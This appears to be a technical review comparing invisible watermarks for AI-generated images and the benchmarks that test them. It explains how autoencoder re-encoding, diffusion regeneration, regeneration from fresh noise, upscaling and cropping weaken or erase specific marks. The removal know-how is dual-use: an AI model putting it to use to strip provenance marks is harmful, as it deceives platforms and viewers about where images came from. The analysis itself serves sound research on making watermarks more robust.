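The extractor read 99% of the bits correctly in unaltered images, 95% after a crop to a tenth of the area and 88% after fairly strong JPEG compression. Much of this robustness comes from the damage simulated in training. In a smaller experiment, an extractor trained without simulated damage did no better than chance on JPEG-compressed images, while one trained with it read 90% of the bits correctly. The simulated damage did not include an autoencoder pass.

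### Why re-encoding drops the payload

Fernandez and colleagues put 1,000 marked images through several autoencoders at various compression levels. Most brought bit accuracy close to 50% only when they damaged the picture badly, with a PSNR below 26 decibels against the unmarked version. The generator's own autoencoder, with its original decoder, erased the mark at more than 29 decibels, which means at most half the squared error.

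The reason lies in where the payload is stored. It is in the weights of Dₘ, and the latent z contains none of it. Since Dₘ(z) looks almost the same as D(z), the encoder should turn it back into something close to z. The original decoder then draws roughly the picture it would have drawn in the first place:

D(E(Dₘ(z))) ≈ D(z)

A latent doesn't specify every fine detail, so the decoder has to fill some in. Fine-tuning changes how it does so. When the original decoder rebuilds the image, it fills in the detail as it did before fine-tuning, without the mark. Fernandez and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that this pass alters the same band of detail that holds the watermark.

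A stronger mark would not necessarily help. Stable Signature's marked images have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels relative to their unmarked versions, so the change is nearly as large as StegaStamp's. Yet the mark fails against the one autoencoder whose code does not represent it. In the noise theorem, L is probably very small for this encoder and mark.

Fernandez and colleagues call it a strong assumption that an attacker has access to the matching autoencoder, because a provider need not release the original decoder. This is true for a company with a private autoencoder, but their own generator used the same one as Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone can download. A person who opens a marked image in an editor built on that autoencoder could therefore erase the payload without knowing it was there.

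Regeneration with a latent diffusion model also begins with an encoder and ends with a decoder. *Invisible Watermarks* (Hwang, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, applied one round of noising and denoising to 5,000 images with Stable Signature marks. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector found none of the marks, the same result as in *WAVES*. The AUROC was 0.56, close to guessing. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the autoencoder, which alone might have made the marks undetectable.

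*ONRW* puts the mark in an image's estimated starting noise and avoids this weakness by leaving the decoder unchanged. The latent must then contain the mark, so a later pass through a similar autoencoder can preserve it. The paper reports strong resistance to compression by neural autoencoders, as one would expect from this design.

### Learned codecs and JPEG AI

JPEG AI is the first international standard for image compression based on networks trained end to end. Its files hold an autoencoder's latent, rounded and packed into as few bits as possible. If a website or messaging service adopted the format, every picture it handled, watermarked or not, would pass through an autoencoder.

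*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarks and 34 kinds of processing, provides the broadest recent evidence on learned compression. It includes a compression autoencoder based on a 2018 design. In tests on 1,000 images from each of two collections, the autoencoder was among the most damaging kinds of processing, along with single and repeated regeneration by the image generator FLUX. All three pushed the bit accuracy of most post-hoc watermarks towards 50%.

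Abud and colleagues also compared 24 post-hoc marks on small and large images, with 400 images of each size. The table gives average bit accuracy:

| Processing | 299 × 299 pixels | 2040 × 1300 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 50 | 80% | 93% |
| Restoration networks and defences against adversarial perturbations | 83% | 91% |
| Regeneration | 63% | 69% |

Watermarks in large images survive JPEG compression better because most detectors shrink a picture to between 224 and 512 pixels a side before checking for the watermark. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels much of the fine damage. It helps far less when a model has redrawn the content. The regeneration row combines results for the compression autoencoder, diffusion and instruction-based editing, so it doesn't show how much damage learned compression does alone.

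The benchmark does not cover JPEG AI, and there appears to be no published test of hidden watermarks under the standard. The 2018 network's results suggest that JPEG AI could also damage watermarks, but JPEG AI uses a different network. The effect would also depend on the quality setting, because a file with more bits can keep more of the fine detail that contains the mark.

Researchers have studied how JPEG AI affects forensic detectors, which look for accidental traces of AI generation or editing. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) found that ordinary JPEG compression hides these traces, so detectors miss AI-generated images. JPEG AI instead made detectors flag more genuine photographs, presumably because its decoder network leaves traces like those of an image generator. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) found that the codec's rounding leaves a pattern that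 can help distinguish JPEG AI compression from AI generation.

A watermark detector is less likely to make that mistake, because it looks for a chosen payload and not for signs of a neural network. The greater risk is that it misses a watermark. JPEG AI can redraw even visible details wrongly, and *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts* (2024) collected 46,440 examples. It is not yet known whether JPEG AI also loses invisible watermarks.

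### Upscaling and photo enhancement

Developers train AI upscalers such as Real-ESRGAN to restore clean, sharp images from deliberately degraded copies. These upscalers remove noise and compression damage and generate detail that the input lacks. They can remove a faint watermark as if it were damage, and the new texture may cover what remains.

Abud and colleagues tested Real-ESRGAN and MPRNet, a restoration network that removes noise, blur and rain streaks. Both erased some marks, but they were less effective than methods designed to remove watermarks that changed the picture by the same amount. The middle row of the table suggests that this kind of processing is considerably milder than full regeneration, though that row averages both networks with several defences against adversarial perturbations.

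Forensic traces seem to be more fragile. *TGIF2* (2026), a benchmark of images with AI-edited regions, tested methods that try to locate the edited area. It measured their accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly flagged pixels. Enlarging the images by ordinary interpolation lowered the average score by 0.02 to 0.11, while Real-ESRGAN lowered it by 0.51 to 0.80. So the detail Real-ESRGAN generates caused most of the drop, not the larger size. A watermark trained to withstand damage could hold up better than these accidental traces, and the drop in F1 can't be converted into a detection rate for watermarks.

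Neither benchmark tests whether the automatic enhancement in phones and photo apps erases watermarks, though such enhancement may process far more pictures than deliberate removal attempts do.

An upscaler can also add a watermark. Fernandez and colleagues shrank 5,000 ordinary photographs and enlarged them again with a model that used their fine-tuned decoder. The extractor then read 98% of the payload bits. This shows that a payload identifies the decoder that produced the pixels, even when the picture began as a photograph. The test is not evidence that Stable Signature survives upscaling, because the photographs had no watermark before they were enlarged.

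The same thing happened when a model filled in missing parts of photographs. Bit accuracy was 99% for the whole decoded picture. It fell to 89% when the original pixels were pasted back around the filled-in area, which covered 27% of the picture on average.

### Blur, new texture and PSNR

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the compression autoencoders scored higher than the diffusion model on PSNR and on SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, but produced blurrier-looking images.

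For example, suppose the code records that a patch of the image is grass but not where each blade is. The autoencoder's decoder then draws the average, a smooth green. If the brightness of real grass varies around that average with variance s², the smooth patch has an average squared error of s².

A diffusion model draws new blades instead. They look right, but they are in different places from the real ones and add their own variance of s². The errors add up:

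s² + s² = 2s²

Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by 3 decibels. If the brightness typically varies by 3% of the full range, the blurred patch of grass has a PSNR of about 30.5 decibels, and the convincing patch, with twice the squared error, has about 27.4. A chart of detection rate against PSNR can therefore make an autoencoder seem to damage the image less than a diffusion model does, even when most people would prefer the diffusion model's picture.

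Scores that ignore the original have the opposite fault, because they can miss large changes to the image. Abud and colleagues used two such measures, one for technical quality and one for visual appeal. Images regenerated by FLUX scored at or near the top on both, and could score higher than the marked images they replaced. Yet they had changed a great deal according to LPIPS, which uses a neural network to compare two images. A portrait could do well on the first two measures even if regeneration had given it a different person's face.

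## Watermarks placed in the generator's starting noise

Tree-Ring, which held up well in Zhao and colleagues' tests, hides its pattern in the generator's starting noise instead of in the image's fine texture.

### How noise becomes layout

Given the same prompt but different starting noise, a generator may produce a dog facing left in one picture and right in the other. Many samplers, the procedures that turn noise into an image step by step, add no further randomness, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the image, including its composition. A pattern hidden in the noise therefore influences the whole picture.

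*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach. It describes the watermark as making minor changes to the layouts the generator might produce, which nobody can distinguish from the ordinary variation between images. The watermark therefore affects how the picture is laid out instead of being added on top of a finished one, although *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) found that Tree-Ring also leaves a slight ripple that doesn't depend on the image's content.

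### Running the generator backwards

Inversion needs a sampler without added randomness, such as the widely used DDIM. As before, a is near 1 for an almost clean latent and near 0 for static. Each step of generation goes like this:

1. The network estimates the noise ε̂ in the current latent x.
2. The sampler removes it to get a guess at the finished latent: x̂₀ = (x − √(1 − a²) · ε̂) / a.
3. The sampler mixes that guess with the same estimated noise at a slightly lower noise level: new x = a′ · x̂₀ + √(1 − a′²) · ε̂, where a′ is a little larger than a.

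To invert an image, the detector encodes it as a latent and runs the same steps with a′ slightly *smaller* than a, so the latent becomes noisier with each step. After about 50 steps, the result is an estimate of the starting noise.

The recovered starting noise is never exact. Retracing a step perfectly requires the network's noise estimate for the noisier latent. The detector hasn't reached that latent yet, so it uses the estimate for the current one. This works as long as the estimates change little between steps. The detector usually doesn't know the prompt, so it runs the inversion with an empty one. For unaltered images, these errors hardly matter. In *Gaussian Shading*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) read more than 99.9% of payload bits correctly with 10, 25, 50 or 100 generation steps, whether or not they used the same number for inversion.

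### Tree-Ring

Tree-Ring puts its pattern in the Fourier transform of the noise, which describes the noise as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole image to very fine ones.

1. The provider draws ordinary Gaussian noise and takes the Fourier transform of one channel of the latent.
2. The provider replaces the values for the broadest waves, those inside a small circle, with a secret key. With the default radius of 10, that is a little over 300 of the channel's 4,096 values.
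3. The provider reverses the transform and generates the image as usual.

The key consists of concentric rings, each with a single value. Rotating an image also rotates its Fourier transform, and a ring looks the same when turned around its centre, so the key should survive rotation. Wen and colleagues draw the ring values from a bell curve to stay close to the noise the model normally starts from. They also tried a key of zeros, which withstood rotation even better. But it departs further from normal noise, and a provider can't use it to tell several models apart.

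To check an image, the detector inverts it, takes the Fourier transform of the estimated noise, and compares the values yᵢ inside the circle with the key values kᵢ:

η = (1/σ²) · Σ |kᵢ − yᵢ|²

Here σ² is the average of |yᵢ|² over the circle, and a small η means a close match. Wen and colleagues assume that the values for an unmarked image follow a bell curve, which gives η a noncentral chi-squared distribution. The detector uses this distribution to calculate the probability that an unmarked image would match this closely by chance, and it flags the image when that probability is below the chosen false alarm rate.

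Wen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.935 for the ring key on images rotated by 75 degrees. Hwang and colleagues got 0.463 when they reproduced the test, no better than guessing, although their results on unaltered and blurred images were close to Wen's. They concluded that detection depends heavily on the recovered noise resembling the original noise.

Tree-Ring also carries very little information. Its detector reports only whether an image has the watermark, and *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) notes that the method can reliably distinguish only a small number of keys.

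### Gaussian Shading

Yang and colleagues wanted a payload long enough to identify a user. Their method uses the sign of every value in the noise.

1. The provider takes a 256-bit payload and copies it 64 times, which gives 16,384 bits, one for each value in the latent.
2. The provider encrypts these bits with a secret key, so that they look random.
3. Each encrypted bit m chooses half of the bell curve. A 0 means that the program draws the value from the negative half, and a 1 means the positive half. In a formula, z = Φ⁻¹((m + u)/2), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
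4. The model generates the image from these values.

The encrypted bits are 0 and 1 equally often, so the values together follow the ordinary bell curve. For a single image, the noise has the same distribution as unmarked noise.

The detector inverts the image, converts the recovered signs to bits, decrypts them, and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each payload bit. It then counts how many of the 256 results match the payload. On an unmarked image, the decrypted bits are practically coin flips, so the coin-flip formula is safer here than for a trained detector. For a false alarm rate of one in a million, the detector needs 167 matches, or about 65%. When Yang and colleagues ran it on 50,000 unmarked photographs, the measured false alarm rates closely followed the formula.

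To test how firmly the payload is tied to the picture, they also flipped a random share of the recovered signs and generated the image again from the altered noise. The payload stayed readable when they flipped fewer than 40% of the signs, and high flip rates changed the picture a great deal.

### The pseudorandom-code watermark

With a fixed key and payload, Gaussian Shading gives every image the same pattern of signs. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) changes the pattern for every image while keeping it recognisable to whoever holds the key. It uses a pseudorandom code, a cryptographic tool that *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) introduced to replace the randomness in a generator.

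1. The provider creates a key, which contains a secret list of roughly 16,000 parity checks and a secret pattern of sign flips. Each check names three positions in the noise.
2. For each new image, the program draws a fresh string of plus and minus signs that satisfies the checks: once the secret flips are undone, the three signs in every check multiply to plus one. It then reverses just under 2% of the signs at random, which helps to hide the structure.
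3. The program draws ordinary Gaussian noise, keeps the size of each value and gives it the sign from the string.

The detector inverts the image and works out, for each value, the expected original sign as a number sᵢ between −1 and 1. A large recovered value gives a number near one of the ends, because an inversion error is unlikely to have changed its sign. A value near zero counts for little. The detector multiplies the three numbers in each check to get ŝ, and converts the product into a score, ℓ = ln((1 + ŝ)/(1 − ŝ)), which is positive when the check seems to hold. With F as the highest acceptable false alarm rate, the test in Gunn and colleagues' paper simplifies to this condition for flagging an image:

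Σ ℓ ≥ √(2 · ln(1/F) · Σ ℓ²)

In an image made without knowledge of the key, each score is as likely to be negative as positive, so the scores mostly cancel. Gunn and colleagues prove that, for any such image, the sum reaches the threshold with probability at most F. Their proof requires no calibration on unmarked images.

Without the key, the strings look random, even to someone who has many of them. This assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that a certain kind of noisy equation is hard to solve. No efficient test can then distinguish marked from unmarked images, so the mark can't reduce quality or variety in any way that such a test would measure. Gunn and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images to tell them apart. It recognised every other watermark they tried perfectly but did no better than chance on theirs. Still, their practical settings don't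 fully meet the conditions of the proof, and they advise against using the scheme where undetectability is critical.

### Why mild regeneration leaves the mark readable

A denoiser best preserves the patterns that vary most between clean images, such as the positions of large shapes and of light and dark areas. The new picture therefore encodes to a latent with much the same broad features as the old one, and inversion produces noise that resembles the original. Tree-Ring benefits directly because its key is in the broadest waves. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) similarly explain in *Image Watermarks Are Removable Using Controllable Regeneration from Clean Noise* that mild regeneration starts from a slightly noisy copy of the marked latent, so part of the mark carries over into the new picture.

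Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom code use fine waves as well as broad ones, and regeneration changes many of their signs. They cope through redundancy, but not equally well. Suppose that inversion gets each sign right with the same probability and that the errors are independent. (The last column ignores the 2% of signs that the pseudorandom code reverses on purpose.)

| Recovered signs that are right | Gaussian Shading payload bits that are right | Three-sign checks that hold |
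|---|---|---|
| 55% | 79% | 50.05% |
| 60% | 95% | 50.4% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 53.2% |
| 80% | practically 100% | 60.8% |

A vote among 64 copies amplifies a slight lead in correct signs, whereas a three-sign parity check shrinks it, because one wrong sign makes the check fail. With about 16,000 checks, chance alone moves the share that hold by around 0.4 percentage points, so a result of 50.4% would be indistinguishable from chance, while 53.2% would be clearly above it. Two-sign checks would hold more often, 52% of the time when 60% of the signs are right. Gunn and colleagues found that they made the mark more robust, but chose three-sign checks because someone without the key can quickly detect a mark that uses two-sign checks.

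Gaussian Shading can be detected even when the recovered noise correlates only weakly with the original. If their correlation is ρ, the share of matching signs is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. A correlation of 0.16 gives 55% matching signs, which is enough for a bit accuracy of 79%, well above the 65% that the detector requires. *Hidden in the Noise* reports a similar result for its own starting-noise watermark, WIND. The recovered noise drifted away from the original over as many as 50 successive regenerations, but the slight remaining correlation kept the detection rate very high.

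### Where inversion goes wrong

Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, argue that the whole approach has a built-in weakness. They derive an upper limit on the distance between the pattern that the provider embedded and the pattern that the detector recovers:

distance ≤ (1 + L_edit) · L_generation · L_inversion · r

The number r is the error that inversion makes even on an unaltered image. Each L is the largest factor by which one operation can stretch the distance between two inputs. Yeh and colleagues show that L is above 1 for both generation and inversion, so a small change in the pixels can grow into a larger one in the recovered noise. The detector accepts an image only if the distance stays below a threshold R, and a lower false alarm rate requires a smaller R. If R falls to r or below, the detector will start missing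 unaltered marked images.

Their experiments with Tree-Ring fit this account. The recovered pattern was some distance from the key even on untouched images, and using more inversion steps reduced that distance only slightly. Rotating an image by just 5 degrees increased the distance, even though rotation doesn't change the rings themselves. This happened because a diffusion model doesn't treat a tilted picture as a tilted copy of the upright one. Cropping and some rotations did more damage than blurring or light JPEG compression.

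Yeh and colleagues conclude that further work on these marks is counterproductive and recommend post-hoc watermarks instead. That conclusion is too strong for regeneration. The formula sets an upper limit on the error but doesn't show that the error usually reaches it, and it assumes an ideal denoiser and an exactly invertible sampler. Regeneration also removed nearly all of the faint post-hoc marks in the 2023 experiments, whereas a starting-noise mark can survive regeneration.

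Cropping is a more serious problem for marks that rely on the signs of the noise values. In Gaussian Shading, a value's position determines which bit of the secret key decrypts it. If a crop shifts the image by one latent cell (8 pixels in Stable Diffusion), the detector uses the wrong key bit for each value and recovers a random payload, unless it first finds the right alignment. According to *FARI* (2026), some newer methods, such as GaussMarker, combine a Tree-Ring pattern with a payload in the signs to make up for this weakness.

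Regenerating the image with a different autoencoder also causes errors. The detector's encoder matches the decoder that produced the original image, so it can recover roughly the latent that decoder used. If another autoencoder has regenerated the image, the recovered latent shifts, and inversion starts from the wrong latent.

### Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom code compared

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Gaussian Shannon*, published the most useful direct comparison in March 2026. They generated 1,000 images per experiment with three versions of Stable Diffusion and set a strict false alarm rate of one in a million. They put the images through two learned compression networks, and separately through 100 steps of noising and denoising with a diffusion model that had learned from ImageNet photographs. Their own method, also called Gaussian Shannon, adds an error-correcting code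 to the repeated payload of Gaussian Shading. The ranges cover the three versions of Stable Diffusion:

| Watermark | Detected after compression network 1 | After compression network 2 | After diffusion regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 39–43% | 6% | 23–26% |
| Pseudorandom code | 67–70% | 12–16% | 14–16% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Gaussian Shannon | 100% | 94–95% | 95–96% |

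The gap between Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom code is far too large to be chance, but it may overstate their difference in robustness. Zhang and colleagues count a mark as detected when enough payload bits match. That appears to test the pseudorandom code by its decoder, which reads out the message. Gunn and colleagues say the decoder is less robust than the detector described above. The results are consistent with this reading. After diffusion regeneration, the code's detection rate was almost the same as the share of images from which it recovered every payload bit (14–15%), as expected if an image counted only when decoding succeeded completely.

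The detector probably would not have done much better for a typical image. After diffusion regeneration, Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy was 91–92%. Each bit is decided by a vote among 64 copies, so that accuracy corresponds to roughly 59% of the signs being right. At that rate, only about 50.3% of the three-sign checks hold, which is within the range of chance. Giving more weight to the large values helps, but probably not enough. The table therefore most likely reflects a real difference between the two designs, even if the size of the gap depends on the scoring.

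Gunn and colleagues reported much better results for the pseudorandom code. None of their ten kinds of attack, including regeneration by a diffusion model and by two compression networks, brought the detection rate below 99% while keeping the FID under 70. (FID measures how much two collections of images differ. Their marked images scored about 64 before any attack.) But they allowed one false alarm in a hundred and used a slower, more accurate inversion method. They also generated images with a guidance scale of 3, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 7.5. A higher guidance scale makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, which makes the starting noise harder to recover when the detector doesn't have the prompt.

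Gaussian Shading's advantage also shrinks when the payload must be recovered without errors. After diffusion regeneration, its detector recovered the entire payload correctly from only 8–9% of images, fewer than the pseudorandom code did, while Gaussian Shannon's rate was 65–67%. Exact recovery is necessary when the watermark stores licence terms, though a platform that compares the reading with a list of known users can tolerate some wrong bits.

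Zhang and colleagues left Tree-Ring out of their regeneration test. Under their seven ordinary distortions, its average detection rate was about 90%, compared with 99.9% for Gaussian Shading and 83–86% for the pseudorandom code, all at the same strict false alarm rate. Benchmarks that do test Tree-Ring against regeneration give conflicting results on how well it survives.

### Regeneration from fresh noise

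All the regeneration described so far starts from a version of the marked image, and adding more noise to it leaves less of the watermark. At the extreme, the generator starts from entirely new noise, and ordinary regeneration would lose the picture as well as the watermark. CtrlRegen, a method from Liu and colleagues, avoids this by guiding the generator with information about the marked image's content and layout, so that it produces much the same scene.

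At a false alarm rate of 1%, this lowered Tree-Ring's detection rate from 99% to 12%. The rate for StegaStamp, the strongest of the post-hoc marks in the 2023 tests, fell from 100% to 1%, the rate expected for unmarked images. Liu and colleagues report that their images also stayed closer to the originals than images from ordinary regeneration that weakened the mark about as much.

A starting-noise watermark survives mild regeneration because the new image still depends partly on the original noise. Starting from fresh noise removes that dependence, however much redundancy the watermark has. Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom code rely on the same dependence, so they should also be vulnerable, although Liu and colleagues' main figures don't cover them.

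Tree-Ring's 12% is still well above the 1% expected by chance. The guidance passes on some of the original layout, which partly came from the marked noise, so a trace of the pattern may return with it. Zhao and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that the mark is gone, because the guidance lets information about the marked image bypass the noisy code.

A watermark can affect how a picture looks without affecting anything a viewer cares about. Many different noise patterns produce an acceptable picture of the same scene, and only a few of them contain the mark.

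### What these marks cost

Only someone with the generator can read a starting-noise mark, because inversion uses the model's own network. Wen and colleagues see this as an advantage because attackers can't check whether they have removed the mark. But a newspaper or social media platform has to ask the provider to check each image, or use a checking service that the provider runs. The provider also has to control the sampling, so these marks don't suit photographs, or models that people run on their own computers, where they can choose the starting noise.

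Detection is slow as well, since a standard inversion needs about 50 passes through the image generator, while a post-hoc detector needs one pass through a fairly small network. That may be acceptable for a disputed picture, but it is a lot of computation for a large platform. Detection could become faster. Yang and colleagues lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images when they inverted in 10 steps, and *FARI* proposes inversion in a single step.

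The third drawback is a loss of variety. Gunn and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten prompts and used LPIPS, the neural network comparison, to measure the average difference between images from the same prompt. Unmarked images scored 0.757 and those with the pseudorandom code 0.759, but those with Gaussian Shading scored 0.650. The loss was visible in the images of a red rose breaking through a block of ice, where Gaussian Shading put the flower in the same place every time.

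Yang and colleagues' proof that their method leaves quality unchanged doesn't rule out this loss of variety, because the proof covers one image at a time and the loss appears when a provider uses the same key and payload for many images. A new key for each image would restore the variety, but the detector would then have to know which key to try. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) addresses this by using a pseudorandom code to store a 32-bit seed in the image. That seed could become the weak point under heavy regeneration, since it depends on the same kind of parity checks that did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

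## What benchmark comparisons show

Before 2024, each group that tested a watermark chose its own images, transformations and threshold. *WAVES* lists six of these evaluations. Each covered two to twelve transformations. Only three included regeneration, and none measured detection and image quality together over a range of strengths. *WAVES* aimed to replace them with one test, and the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* calls it the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind.

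### One test for three kinds of mark

*WAVES* tests watermarked images against 26 transformations: 12 distortions such as JPEG compression, rotation and blur, 6 forms of regeneration, and 8 adversarial attacks, which make small calculated changes to mislead a detector. It uses 5,000 images each from DiffusionDB (pictures made with Stable Diffusion), MS-COCO (photographs) and the output of OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The team chose the images that an automatic measure rated most visually appealing, so the results may not hold for plainer ones.

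The benchmark focuses on one watermark of each type: StegaStamp (post-hoc), Stable Signature (decoder-based) and Tree-Ring (starting-noise). Earlier studies had found these three more robust than the alternatives. The target generator was Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the diffusion passes used the older version 1.4 because someone who regenerates an image often won't have the provider's model.

The table gives the average share of marked images that each detector caught at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

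| Transformation | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% |
| Compression autoencoder | 83.2% | 51.6% | 100% |
| Autoencoder of the kind used in image generators | 99.0% | 21.7% | 100% |
| One diffusion pass | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% |
| Two diffusion passes | 51.0% | 0.1% | 94.1% |
| Four diffusion passes | 44.3% | 0.0% | 90.9% |

In the autoencoder tests, re-encoding removed Stable Signature's payload but left Tree-Ring's mark readable, which is consistent with their designs. StegaStamp, which was trained to survive being photographed from a screen, did best of the three.

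### What an average over strengths hides

Each percentage is an average over several strengths. JPEG compression had five, from light to very severe. Tree-Ring's average detection rate across them was 92.9%, but *WAVES* also reports that detection fell below 70% for at least one. Given that average, this can have happened at only one setting, and the other four must have averaged at least 98.6%. So most levels of JPEG compression hardly affected detection, while one, presumably the most severe, made about a third of Tree-Ring's marks undetectable.

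The benchmark also tested the single diffusion pass at five strengths, from 40 to 200 steps of added noise. Tree-Ring's detection rate was below 95% at every strength and above 70% at one or more. If it fell steadily as the noise rose, it was between 70% and 95% at the lightest strength and below 60% at the heaviest. A benchmark that stopped at 120 steps would have given the same watermark a higher average.

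According to the appendix of *WAVES*, each pass in the two-pass row used half as many steps as the single pass, and each pass in the four-pass row used a quarter, so the total number of steps stayed the same. The four-pass row therefore doesn't show what happens when someone regenerates a picture four times at full strength.

Average detection scores are also a poor guide to how well a watermark traces an image to its user. In a separate test, the detector had to identify the right user from a million. It succeeded for 25.8% of Tree-Ring images and 76.6% of StegaStamp images after one diffusion pass, and for 11.0% and 68.7% after four.

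### Does Tree-Ring survive regeneration?

Zhao et al. and Saberi et al. both concluded that the Tree-Ring watermark resists regeneration. *WAVES* states that Tree-Ring does not, and notes that this contradicts Zhao et al.'s result.

The conflict with Saberi and colleagues is mostly about measurement. They reported AUROC, which for Tree-Ring was 0.98 when they applied 20% of the noise schedule and 0.93 at 30%. Suppose the detector's scores for marked and unmarked images follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.98 then puts the centres 2.9 standard deviations apart. But a false alarm rate of 0.1% requires a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the unmarked centre, so more than half of the marked images fall short of it:

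| AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 72% | 43% |
| 0.93 | 41% | 16% |

Real scores may not follow this pattern exactly, and 100 unmarked images are too few to measure a 0.1% false alarm rate directly. Still, a watermark can have an AUROC that suggests robustness yet be detected as poorly as in *WAVES*.

Zhao and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with it, because they did report a detection rate at a fixed threshold, of 100% on one set of 500 images and 99.8% on the other. Differences between the studies could contribute to the conflict.

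The first difference is the strength of the noise. Their Tree-Ring test used 60 steps, towards the light end of the range in *WAVES*. In their other experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.23 at 50 steps and 0.57 at 200, so the heaviest setting in *WAVES* was more than twice as noisy. This explains much of the gap between their result and the 61.2% average, but not all of it, because *WAVES* found less than 95% of the marks even at 40 steps.

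They also allowed a false alarm rate of 1% instead of 0.1%. Under the bell-curve model, a detection rate of 99.8% at their threshold would fall to about 98% at the stricter one. That drop is also too small to close the gap, though a detector whose scores have longer tails could lose more.

The likeliest remaining explanation for the Tree-Ring results is the regenerating model, though this isn't established because none of these studies changed only the model. Zhao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, apparently the same model that had made the marked pictures, whereas *WAVES* switched to version 1.4. A different model may shift the latent in ways that inversion can't undo. The choice of model certainly matters for other marks. In *WAVES*, Stable Signature was almost undetectable after one diffusion pass, but Zhang and colleagues, who used a different model, still detected about a quarter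 of its marks at a much stricter threshold.

Tree-Ring watermarks can survive light regeneration, perhaps mainly when the regenerating model is similar to the one that made the image. The detector misses a large share of them when regeneration adds more noise or its threshold is stricter. Calling Tree-Ring "robust" or "not robust" means little without stating these conditions.

The studies hardly disagree about autoencoders. Zhao and colleagues tested Tree-Ring against learned compression only at a middle setting. The average in *WAVES* is lower, at 83.2%, because of the heavier settings, which also degraded the picture much more than average. In *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking*, Aistov, Abud and colleagues (2026) detected all of Tree-Ring's marks at a 1% false alarm rate after a plain pass through a generator's autoencoder.

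### What happened to the picture

In *WAVES*, blurring and a single diffusion pass each made Stable Signature practically undetectable, but the average quality loss was 1.204 for the blur and 0.300 for the diffusion pass. Comparing the two by detection alone leaves out this difference, which matters because few people would want to use the heavily blurred images.

*WaTeRFlow* (2025) tested watermarks in images that a model had turned into video, and found that heavy noise could suppress the watermarks but severely damaged the pictures. The paper describes regeneration at such strengths as unlikely to be a realistic threat. A useful benchmark result therefore plots detection against image quality instead of giving a single percentage.

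Image quality is harder to measure than watermark detection. *WAVES* combines eight quality measures in four groups: PSNR, SSIM and normalised mutual information, which compare each image with its reference pixel by pixel or region by region; FID and a variant of it; LPIPS; and two automatic scores for visual appeal and visible flaws.

*WAVES* rescales each measure so that 0.1 and 0.9 mark the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the processed images, as its appendix explains. It then averages the measures within each of four groups and averages the four results. LPIPS is alone in its group, so it makes up a quarter of the total, while PSNR makes up only a twelfth. The scale is also relative, so a loss of 0.3 has no fixed meaning for a viewer. Adding a batch of harsher transformations to the benchmark would change every existing score, even though the pictures stayed the same.

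For Tree-Ring images from DiffusionDB, the eight measures ranked the transformations in nearly the same order, which was the reason for merging the measures. Results in other comparisons are less consistent. Aistov and colleagues regenerated DiffusionDB-style images with the generator FLUX, either once or repeatedly. Repeated passes did more damage than a single pass by PSNR (20.1 decibels against 21.7) and by LPIPS (0.258 against 0.205, where higher means a larger difference). But repeated passes scored better on CLIP-IQA (0.856 against 0.840), which rates an image without comparing it to the original.

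The rule for combining quality and detection can matter just as much. *WAVES* ranks transformations first by how much quality is lost when detection drops to 95%. For StegaStamp, this puts a single diffusion pass first and rotation fifth, because detection fell to 95% at a smaller quality loss for diffusion (0.331) than for rotation (0.423). Ranking by average detection would reverse their order, since the detector still found 94.3% of the marks on average after diffusion but only 35.7% after rotation.

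I would be wary of either order if the question were practical, because pixel comparisons punish rotation severely.

Rotating an image moves every pixel, but a viewer still sees the same picture at an angle. A detector can try straightening the image before it reads the watermark, but it can't restore texture that a diffusion model has replaced.

Changing the task also changes the rankings. When the detector only had to find Tree-Ring's mark, a single diffusion pass ranked fifth and four passes seventh. When it had to identify one user among a million, with lower cut-offs of 70% and 40%, four passes ranked first and the single pass sixth. *WAVES* acknowledges that other thresholds and quality measures might change its rankings.

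### The "Erasing the Invisible" contest

Unlike a benchmark, which applies a fixed list of transformations, a contest lets people look for any method that works. The NeurIPS 2024 competition "Erasing the Invisible" asked entrants to remove watermarks from images while preserving image quality. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and the final standings.

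The competition had two tracks with 300 images each. In the "beige-box" track, entrants knew which watermarking methods the organisers had used, but not their settings. Half of these images carried a modified StegaStamp watermark and half a variant of Tree-Ring. In the "black-box" track, entrants had no information about the watermarks.

The organisers scored detection at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, with thresholds based on 10,000 unmarked images. For quality they used a weighted mix of the same eight kinds of measure as *WAVES*. Lower was better on both counts. The published totals match the formula

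total = √(detection² + quality²)

which is the distance from a perfect result of zero on each.

| Track | Place | Marks still detected | Quality loss | Total |
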